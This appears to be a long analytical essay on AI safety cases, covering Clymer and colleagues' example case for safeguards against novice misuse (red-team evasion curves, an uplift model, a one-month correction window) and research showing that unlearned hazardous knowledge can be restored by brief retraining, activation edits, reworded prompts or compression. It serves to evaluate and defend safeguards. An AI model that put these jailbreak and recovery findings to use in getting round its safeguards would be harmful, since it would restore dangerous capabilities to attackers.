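In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A government-appointed investigation committee reported in 2012 that a "safety myth" had kept the government and the power companies from treating a severe accident as a real possibility. The IAEA similarly concluded in its 2015 report that operators had assumed their plants were too safe for an accident on this scale, that regulators had not challenged the assumption, and that the country was not sufficiently prepared as a result.

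The IAEA afterwards changed its design standards. New plants must allow staff to connect portable equipment for power and cooling if an extreme event disables the permanent systems. Designers estimate the "coping time", which is how long the plant can manage without the portable equipment. Staff must be able to install the equipment within that time, with a margin, and the estimate of installation time should be based on drills where possible. Designers must also show that staff could deliver the equipment in bad conditions, for example if the disaster has destroyed the roads.

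Supporters of bounded claims can fairly cite Fukushima as a case in which belief in absolute safety left people unprepared. But a numerical claim might not have protected them, because a power company that put the yearly chance of a meltdown at one in a million might have neglected its drills just as badly. The IAEA guards against such neglect by requiring emergency preparations even for accidents that designers have practically eliminated. For AI, this suggests that the commitment to correct failures matters at least as much as the stated probability of failure.

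### The claims in the example safety case

The attackers of concern in the example are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues leave open how the developer measures harm, but suggest yearly deaths or financial damage. As before, T is the ceiling. The main claims, slightly simplified, are:

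- C0: With its safeguards, the assistant does not add more than T to expected large-scale harm.
  - C1: The assistant could exceed T only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
  - C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, help along that pathway will not exceed T.
    - C2.1: The developer will correct the deployment within one month of finding that risk is rising towards T.
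    - C2.2: The developer's evaluations give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead.
    - C2.3: That bound is currently below T.
  - C3: The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

The three parts of C2 work together. Suppose that on 1 March the bound for the coming month is below T. Even if every safeguard failed that day, risk would stay below T until 1 April, so the developer would have a month to repair them or restrict access. This reasoning holds throughout the deployment only if C2.3 remains true every day, so the developer must keep updating the bound.

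Clymer and colleagues give two versions of C2.1. In their summary, the month starts when the developer finds that risk is rising towards T, as above, but in the full safety case it starts when the developer finds that risk is above T. Only the first version supports C0, because under the second the developer could keep its promise while risk stayed above T for a month.

The developer follows three policies:

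1. Before release, it evaluates the assistant's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T.
2. After release, it keeps evaluating the safeguards. The red team may spend months looking for weaknesses, and it follows public forums and black markets where attackers might find or buy jailbreaks.
3. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer corrects the deployment within a month. It can improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

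The second policy is necessary because far more people use a released assistant than test it. Users who mean no harm may find a universal jailbreak and share it, and novices can then use a method they could never have discovered themselves.

The third policy is not available for open-weight models. Clymer and colleagues exclude these models from their argument but mention that a developer might try to show that such a model strengthens society's defences enough to offset the danger.

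### Measuring the effort of evading safeguards

The evaluation measures how much time an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards. First, experts on the pathway to harm write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. The people who build the safeguards do not see these requests, since they might otherwise tune the safeguards to pass the test. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, provided it demonstrates that the safeguards cover both equally well.

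Each member of the red team then tries to get the requests fulfilled. The developer records the results as a "safeguard evasion cost" curve, which relates the time a tester has spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. A curve contains more information than an average. Suppose one tester gets nothing for 40 hours, then finds a jailbreak and gets 30 requests fulfilled in the next ten. Another gets one request fulfilled every three hours. After 40 hours the second tester leads by 13 requests to none, but after 50 hours the first leads by 30 to about 17. The first tester's curve suggests a universal jailbreak, which would be much more useful to other attackers.

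Some safeguards would distort the results if they operated normally during the test. Besides refusal training and classifiers, the hypothetical developer checks users' identities, bans accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, reports the worst cases to the authorities and pays rewards for reported jailbreaks. Bans would leave testers less time to find jailbreaks, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time they would have needed to open another. A separate team measures this time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust for methods the team cannot legally use.

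The developer also updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A novice who found a universal jailbreak could use only a few answers before the next update, but a tester could work through all the requests in one sitting. To correct for this, the developer updates the tested system after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The limit of three relies on an expert judgement that novices could not benefit from more than three answers a day.

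Testers need reasons to try hard, so the contractors in the example earn a wage and a bonus that rises with the risk they uncover, own no shares in the developer, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. Testers may also attempt the requests in any order, so they can begin with the easiest, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Clymer and colleagues consider this cautious because it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

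Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the tested range. This gives a distribution of how long it takes to get any given number of requests past the safeguards.

### From effort to expected harm

If evasion takes a few minutes or several years, the developer hardly needs a model to interpret the result. For cases in between, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model", where uplift is the harm that the assistant adds to what would happen without it. It uses these quantities:

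- a is the number of attempts novices make in a year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time t they are willing to spend.
- p_none(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t if the assistant does not exist.
- p_pre(t) is the same probability if attackers have the assistant without safeguards.
- p_post(t) is the same probability if attackers have the assistant with safeguards.

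The yearly risk without the assistant is:

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the probability of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying by D gives the expected damage. (The published equation contains p_pre here, but the definitions around it require p_none.) The risk with the safeguarded assistant has the same form:

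R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the difference:

U = R_post − R_none

The developer estimates p_none from experts' judgements and p_pre from experts' judgements and capability tests. It can then work out p_post from the evasion curves. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice makes per week when nothing blocks them, so that r requests take r/Q weeks. Let e(r) be the extra time needed to get those r requests past the safeguards. Then:

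p_post(r/Q + e(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker facing safeguards gets exactly as far as one who faces none, but takes longer. If five weeks of unrestricted work gives a 3% chance of success and the safeguards add ten weeks, the attacker reaches a 3% chance after fifteen weeks.

The following example uses invented numbers. Novices make 100 attempts a year, each success causes $10 million of damage, and T is $5 million a year. Without safeguards, attackers make ten requests a week. Getting ten requests past the safeguards takes two extra weeks, so work that would have taken one week takes three. For simplicity, e(r) is a fixed number rather than a distribution.

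| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with the unprotected assistant | Success with the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 4% | 25% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Expected yearly damage | | $7 million | $67 million | $11 million |

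The last column of percentages follows from the column before it. Attackers who will spend 12 weeks complete four weeks' worth of unrestricted work, which gives a 2% chance of success, as in the first row. Attackers who will spend 24 weeks complete eight weeks' worth, for which the assumed chance is 5%. Those who will spend four weeks complete less than two weeks' worth, which in the model gives no chance of success.

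The uplift is $11 million minus $7 million, or $4 million a year. This is below T, so the developer may release the assistant. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $60 million.

Now suppose the red team finds a method that halves the extra time, so that ten requests take two weeks in total. Attackers with 12 weeks now complete six weeks' worth of work, and those with 24 weeks complete twelve. If six weeks gives a 3% chance and two weeks still gives none, the average probability rises to 1.9% and the uplift to $12 million. Halving the evasion time has tripled the uplift, which is now far above T.

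The same equations can account for protection outside the AI system. If better defences in society halve the damage from each success, D and the uplift both fall by half. Other measures might make attempts less likely to succeed, with or without the assistant.

The model could make a developer too optimistic. If evading the safeguards took long enough, p_post would fall below p_none, and the assistant would appear to reduce crime by wasting attackers' time. Real attackers would stop using it and go back to their old methods, so a cautious developer would use the higher of the two probabilities.

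### Assumptions that the authors admit are false

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some of them are false. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They defend the model by arguing that a developer can make every assumption conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk.

The model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly over time and independent of one another. But news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would never otherwise have tried, and attackers could learn from one another. A conservative developer would set *a* to the number of attempts it would expect after a widely publicised jailbreak.

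The model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they want a fixed number of answers a day. Real attackers would adapt. They might use the assistant only for the few questions that save them months, and look up the rest elsewhere. The developer can partly allow for this by assuming a high daily number, but it is harder to correct for attackers who pick the most valuable questions.

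The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a patient, encouraging assistant persuades more people to try or keeps them trying longer.

The remaining assumption, that nobody can cause large-scale harm in less than two weeks, limits the kinds of harm that the safety case can cover. Clymer and colleagues say that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The approach also becomes difficult where there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests is likely to represent them all.

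Conservative choices can greatly overstate the risk because the inputs multiply. If the developer in the worked example doubled a, D and all the success probabilities to be safe, the estimated uplift would rise eightfold, from $4 million to $32 million. The developer would then have to withhold an assistant even though the best estimate of its uplift is below the ceiling. Clymer and colleagues compare this danger to crying wolf. They consider an uncertain model generally better than none, but advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. It does in the worked example, since the developer's decision would change if the number of attempts were 25% higher than estimated.

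### The one-month grace period

A promise to correct failures within a month is useful only if risk takes longer than a month to reach the ceiling. In the worked example, one month at the unprotected rate of $60 million a year would add $5 million of expected damage, which is the entire yearly ceiling. The grace period can work only if risk does not jump to that rate as soon as the safeguards fail.

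Clymer and colleagues examine this with a simulation. Novices begin attempts at random times and progress slowly while the safeguards work. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. The program then finds the point on the curve for attempts without safeguards that matches each attacker's progress so far, and the attacker continues from there at the faster rate. For example, someone who has reached a 2% chance of success after 12 weeks with safeguards continues like someone who has worked for four weeks without them. After many runs, the program calculates how the yearly rate of damage changes over time.

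The rate rises gradually because most attackers still have weeks of work to do when the jailbreak appears. With the example's settings, the rate passes T after three months and later levels off at a higher value. A developer that restricts access within one month therefore acts in time, even if it cannot repair the safeguards.

The two periods start at different moments, however. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the month in C2.1 begins when the developer finds that risk is rising. Let n be the time it takes to notice, d the grace period and ℓ the time from the collapse of the safeguards until risk passes T. The developer succeeds only if:

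n + d < ℓ

With d at one month and ℓ at three, the developer has less than two months to notice a jailbreak. If criminals keep one to themselves for ten weeks, a correction that meets the one-month deadline will still come too late. This is another reason for the developer to keep searching for jailbreaks after release and to buy them on black markets.

The requirement closely resembles the IAEA's rule that staff must be able to install backup equipment within the coping time. But a plant's coping time depends on physical quantities that engineers can measure, such as heat and water supply, while the three months depend on guesses about how novices behave. Clymer and colleagues do not present the three months as a measurement of any real deployment. Their simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not cause more attempts or change their timing. If it prompted a rush of new attackers,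 ℓ would be shorter. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month grace period arbitrary and say it should depend on the threat. A month would be much too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

Aviation has a stricter standard. Aircraft designers must normally show that no single failure is catastrophic. Under the FAA's definition, which the Federal Register explains, several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A jailbreak that defeated the refusal training and both classifiers together would therefore be a single failure. The safeguards in the example would not meet this requirement by themselves, because risk eventually rises above T after they fail. Safety then depends on people responding in time.

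The FAA lets designers count on pilots to deal with some failures. Designers must consider what information the pilots will have, how complex the response is and how long it takes. The response must not require exceptional skill. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on pilots' errors. If that is true of trained pilots following standard procedures, it is probably also true of managers deciding whether to shut down a profitable product. C2.1 may therefore be the hardest claim in the example to express as a probability, although C0 depends on it.

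### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The evidence for C2.1 is thin. In the full version of their safety case, Clymer and colleagues support it only by citing the three policies, one of which is the promise to correct the deployment within a month, so they use the promise as evidence that the developer will keep it. They recommend elsewhere that developers rehearse their response before release. Records of rehearsals would be much better evidence, particularly if staff had practised restricting access to the product as well as updating classifiers. Many of the other claims rest on "expert assessment", which may be sound but gives an outside reviewer little to check.

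In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, prepared only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. Instead, the people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer presented the work as complete even though it had left many of the identified hazards unresolved or unclassified.

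The assumption was much like the one investigators found in Japan, but here it persisted in a process meant to assess risk. A developer can likewise publish a ceiling, a grace period and an uplift model while its staff privately assume that nothing serious will happen. Bounded claims do not prevent this, but they give outsiders specific things to ask for, such as the latest estimate and the date of the last drill.

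Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers are heading towards the same "paper safety". They complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases at release. Engineers in safety-critical industries begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have recommended safety cases because those industries use them, but if AI developers adopt the name without the methods, the industries' record gives no reason to trust their safety cases.

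The complaint applies only partly to the example of Clymer and colleagues. The developer in their example continues to test, recalculate and correct for as long as the assistant is in use, so the safety case does not end at release. But it begins late, when the assistant already exists and is dangerous without safeguards, and it does not address whether the developer could have trained the assistant differently. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues discuss unlearning and filtering dangerous material from the training data as alternatives, but the example uses neither. Feakins and colleagues would want such choices in the safety case from the start, together with management's reasons for them.

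Feakins and colleagues also want more attention to the organisation behind the model. An earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues implied that arguments about a developer's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that they matter more for the most powerful systems, because people understand those systems poorly and may depend more on a careful organisation to contain them. Bounded claims strengthen the case for this view because they rely on the organisation's future behaviour.

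Some critics would abandon safety cases altogether. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But they are describing safety cases done well, and Greenblatt's objection is about how companies are likely to use them.

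### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for a claim of acceptable risk rather than of impossibility. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, is acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability. Developers may add estimates of risk and must allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model.

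The code contains no common figure for T, so each developer chooses and justifies its own criteria. It sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but no general grace period for correcting failures. Developers of weaker models can still meet the criteria with an inability argument, which shows that a model falls well short of a dangerous tier. Once a model reaches such a tier, its developer has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

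## Whether unlearning removes a capability

A developer whose model has become dangerous can add safeguards or try to remove the dangerous knowledge through unlearning. If unlearning worked perfectly, the developer could again claim that the model cannot cause the harm.

In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge from a model's parameters or only to stop the model from expressing it. The safety claim depends on what a method achieves, which may differ from its aim. A developer can say that the model lacks the knowledge if it has been removed. If it is only hidden, the claim covers only the extraction methods that testers have tried. A developer may also be able to show that recovering the knowledge takes more than a stated amount of retraining.

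### How the methods work

In ordinary training, a program adjusts a model's parameters to make the training texts more probable. A quantity called the loss, L, measures how improbable the model finds a text, and each training step moves the parameters in a direction that reduces L. Gradient ascent reverses this process on a "forget set" of unwanted texts, so that the model finds them less and less probable. Used alone, it can ruin the model's general abilities. Developers therefore usually add a "retain set" of texts whose content the model should keep, and minimise:

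−L(forget set) + λ × L(retain set)

The number λ sets the weight of the retain set. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), pushes the model away from the unwanted texts more gently and does less damage.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity. As a model reads, each of its layers produces lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, describe how RMU chooses a random direction u and trains the model to minimise the sum of two averages:

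‖a(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖² over the retain set

a(x) stands for the model's activations on text x, and a₀(x) for the original model's activations. The first term drives activations on the unwanted topic towards a meaningless point, c·u, and the second keeps activations on other topics unchanged. α balances the two terms.

The paper that introduced RMU also introduced a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Each has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. Researchers usually also run MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure how much other knowledge the model has lost.

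Two other approaches train a new model instead of editing an existing one. In distillation, the developer trains the new model to imitate the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning. In data filtering, the developer removes the unwanted texts before training.

### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

The unlearning method RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, from 64.4% to 29.9%, while lowering its MMLU score by only one percentage point. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) then retrained the model on ten texts from the retain set, which by design did not overlap with the hazardous material. Its biology score rose to 61.6%. With 1,000 such texts, the score recovered completely.

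Łucki and colleagues also raised the score to 64.7% by altering the model's activations as it ran, without changing any parameters, so the parameters must still have held the knowledge. They then trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same topics, and training that copy on ten texts raised its score back to 57.0%. On this measure, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training.

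A sceptic could still suspect that retraining teaches a model some of what it then appears to remember. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to exclude this explanation:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts.
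4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If retraining brings back facts that are not in the retraining data, the model must have kept them through unlearning. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold facts, but it cannot teach the model a date that isn't in the data.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Their "recovery rate" is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge the model had acquired in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method that left its other abilities largely intact. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell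 to 25%, retraining brought back much of the unlearned knowledge.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before making it forget them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. Researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on older knowledge. As a check on the design, the researchers also retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2%, so learning some birthdays gave little help with the rest.

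Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had really lost the fact should have turned out no different, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the set of trained parameters, and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

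Recovering a fact shows that unlearning did not remove it, but a failed attempt may have missed a fact that is still there. Deeb and Roger point out that a model might hide each fact in a different place, so that recovering some would not recover the rest. They tried to create such a model by making it forget certain birthdays while remembering others. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. Other ways of hiding facts could still defeat their test. A developer could claim only that the methods they tested hide knowledge.

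### How little retraining it took

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one published by another team, for a total of 65. They tested these versions with five attacks that change only the prompt and six "tampering" attacks that change the model's parameters or activations. The table gives WMDP biology scores for four of the methods. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on unwanted text are unrelated to the original ones. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant to withstand retraining, and ELM stands for Erasure of Language Memory.

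| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of written answers, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The retraining attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, each step being one adjustment of the parameters. Even so, retraining raised the score by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model useful. A single step added over 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted retraining, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

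Testing with prompts alone can be misleading. In the circuit-breaking row, prompts raised the score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used only prompts in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. One way of rewording the questions restored ELM's score to 57.3%, but RMU withstood the prompts, and they described it as robust. Their RMU model came from Zephyr-7B, as did the model that Łucki and colleagues had restored with ten texts. A developer who relied on the prompt test could claim that RMU hides knowledge from the prompts tried, but not that the knowledge is gone. The narrower claim might still be useful for a model that attackers can reach only through a website.

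Che and colleagues suggest using retraining to estimate how well a model would withstand prompts nobody has invented yet. The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as private attacks devised at the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. A developer could therefore treat the score after retraining as a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts can do, though the estimate was too low for a few models.

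### Why edited models recover

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer one explanation for these quick recoveries. They measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the answer the model was supposed to forget. After unlearning, the neurons that had raised the probability of that answer mostly still did, but others had begun to lower it. Further training can disrupt this new suppression, so that the model gives the old answer again.

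Yang and colleagues' main experiments tested the unlearning of facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B. Six existing methods each reduced accuracy on the unwanted facts to zero. When the researchers retrained the models on a tenth of those facts, accuracy on the others rose to between 18% and 68%. Training on a thousand harmless examples of following instructions raised it to between 14% and 33%, although lucky guesses might account for some of this. They then designed a method that penalises the growth of opposing neurons. It reduced the recovery but did not prevent it, with accuracy reaching 15% after retraining on removed facts and 13% after harmless training.

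*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied the recovery of unlearned knowledge in networks so small that people can read their knowledge directly from the weights. Each network had two layers and learned to recognise several logical patterns, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers made it unlearn one pattern and then trained it only on the others. They counted the lost pattern as recovered if the network could detect 80% of its occurrences within 60 passes through the data.

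The pattern returned in 46% of runs after gradient ascent, in 83% after a "task vector" edit, and in none after distillation. A task vector edit works out how extra training on the pattern would change the weights, then applies the opposite change. Gradient ascent and the task vector edit had barely changed the direction of the weights, and training on the other patterns moved the weights almost straight back towards their original values. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the patterns share features, so that training on some of them restores the others. Large language models may behave differently, but Yang and colleagues' result with harmless data suggests that something similar can happen in them. If so, a user could accidentally undo unlearning by adapting a model to an unrelated task.

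Compression can have the same effect. To run a model on cheaper computers, companies often store each parameter in only four bits, which means rounding it to one of 16 values. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that existing unlearning methods changed the typical parameter by 47 to 828 times less than the gap between these values. Most of the edited parameters therefore round to the same values as the originals.

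After Llama 3.1 8B had unlearned biology by gradient ascent, compressing the model restored some of that knowledge, raising accuracy by no more than seven percentage points. Retraining restored far more in the work of Che and colleagues, but compression did so without anyone attacking the model. Sadhu and colleagues cite earlier research that reported recovery of up to 83%. Compression did not reverse some other unlearning methods, but these had hardly changed the model. In 94 experiments, they lowered accuracy on the unwanted material by an average of 1.6 points, which is within measurement error.

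Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that edits about 3% of the parameters and makes every edit large enough to survive rounding. With this method, compression lowered accuracy on the unwanted material by a further four points. A developer using it could claim that the unlearning survives four-bit compression. That claim would not cover retraining, which can move a parameter by more than one rounding step.

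### When compliance falls but knowledge remains

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports "near-complete removal" of the target knowledge on WMDP, with a 1.7% loss in general ability. But RMU had already brought the WMDP score close to chance in 2024. A low score straight after unlearning is evidence only that the knowledge is hidden, unless tests also fail to recover it.

A method that works on one model may also fail on another. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability into a single score between 0 and 1. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral 7B, but by only 0.01 on Olmo 3 7B and not at all on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers' own improved method had the best score on three of the four models but scored zero on Llama. A developer therefore has to test the model it intends to release rather than rely on someone else's success with a method.

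Some methods reduce a model's compliance with hazardous requests but remove little of its knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a method meant to suppress dangerous skills while protecting closely related legitimate ones, such as checking that a security flaw has been fixed. One version, which uses training, reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all the matching harmless requests. The other version, which edits the weights directly, lowered Gemma-3-4B's WMDP cybersecurity score only from 41.1% to 39.1%.

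These figures come from different models and different versions of the method, so they do not show that a single model complied less while keeping its knowledge. But each supports a narrower claim than the word "unlearning" suggests. Like a refusal rate, the drop in compliance is evidence of what the model will do when asked. The Gemma result suggests that nearly all of the tested knowledge remained.

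### Starting again with a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models can behave almost identically and still differ in what they can quickly relearn. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two hardly differed, so that, judging by outputs alone, it appeared to have unlearned Korean perfectly. They also trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to copy the same outputs.

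All three models then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the fresh copy learned it about as slowly as the model that had no earlier training on Korean. An experiment in which the unwanted skill was multiplication and division had the same result. So even a perfect match in behaviour does not show that a capability is gone.

Developers do not normally have a model to copy that completely lacks the unwanted knowledge, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with models edited by gradient ascent, RMU or a third method. New models trained to imitate these were also much slower to relearn the knowledge than the edited models were, and in some cases almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The new models copied the edited models' behavior, apparently without inheriting the knowledge that remained in the edited models' parameters.

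Training a fresh model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and then repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + αβ × random noise

At α = 0 nothing changes, while α = 1 with β = 1 amounts to starting from scratch. The damaged model then learns to imitate the edited one until it has regained its general abilities. Larger values of α gave more protection but required more computing. At its best, this approach matched training on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% as much computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

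The results on WMDP were weaker. For Gemma 2 2B, the approach slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but the average MMLU score was 4.88% lower. Other methods offered a similar balance of forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

Filtering the training data avoids the need to make a model forget. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, two months after Lee and colleagues called precise filtering impractical at the necessary scale. The filter first searches each document for terms connected with biological threats. Over 90% of documents contain too few to need further checks. A small classifier examines the rest and discards those it classifies as containing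 unwanted knowledge. A stricter version discards every document that the word search flags, about 8% of the main training data.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. The filtered models scored low on the biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When further trained on text about biological threats, they remained substantially resistant to learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as existing post-training methods could withstand.

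A model trained on perfectly filtered data would meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because the missing facts could not have influenced its parameters. But real filters miss some documents, and a capable model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones. O'Brien and colleagues' evidence also comes from fairly small models, which they trained only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on the biology questions. A much more capable model could probably infer more, so filtering might be less effective for it.

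### Recovery cost as a form of claim

The best results for distillation and data filtering both come with a limit on how much retraining the researchers tried. Ronchetti's have one too. Ordinary fine-tuning edits lost half their effect within 30 steps, while both versions of the new method held for the full 100 steps of the test. These results support claims of the following kind. Let A(b) be the highest score that anyone could restore with a retraining budget of b, and let c be the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The developer claims:

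A(b) < c for every b up to B

Makers of safes rate them similarly, by how many minutes they withstand someone with suitable tools. For the filtered models, B was 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. For the small distilled models, it was 500 steps, and relearning had slowed but not stopped.

An absolute claim that an open-weight model will not regain a capability needs a limit, such as a budget B for recovery attempts. Łucki and colleagues accept that further training can always teach a model what it has lost, so no developer can truthfully say that a model will never regain a capability however much anyone retrains it. A claim that includes the budget is still absolute within that limit, and a single successful recovery within B would refute it.

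Testers can establish only a lower bound on A(b), because someone else may find a more efficient way to retrain. For example, Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a published method designed to resist retraining. After trying a wide range of training settings, they restored the model's accuracy to the level they got by retraining the original. A fair budget should therefore include failed attempts as well as the one that works.

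Stating an attacker's budget in training steps or tokens also makes it hard to judge how well a model is protected. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so retraining a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single modern AI chip performing 400 trillion operations per second could finish in under nine hours, and such chips rent for a few dollars an hour. The computing would cost far less than the $1,000 budget that Goemans and colleagues allow a technical non-expert, though the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the model's size. An attacker would also need expertise and 300 million tokens of relevant text, which may be much harder to obtain.

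Even so, a stated budget is more informative than a claim of removal made without a recovery test. The developer can compare the budget with the resources of the attackers its safety case considers. A budget of 16 steps would offer almost no protection against anyone able to retrain a model. A budget of 10,000 steps might deter a novice but probably not a government laboratory, which could train its own model.

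### Knowledge that the user supplies

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this, for example when a search tool had retrieved the information. A model that has never learned anything about a particular virus may still be able to explain a research paper about it to a user who cannot understand the paper alone.

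In this case the model still lacks the knowledge, because the facts came from outside, but the developer cannot infer from this that the model is unable to help. How well filtering protects then depends partly on whether attackers can find the missing material themselves. They may never be able to supply material that is secret or scattered, but filtering may achieve little if the model can search the web and a search engine returns the material in seconds.

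O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped against attackers who supplied information in the prompt, so a developer can combine it with filtering. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information, which an attacker can do if the model's weights are open.

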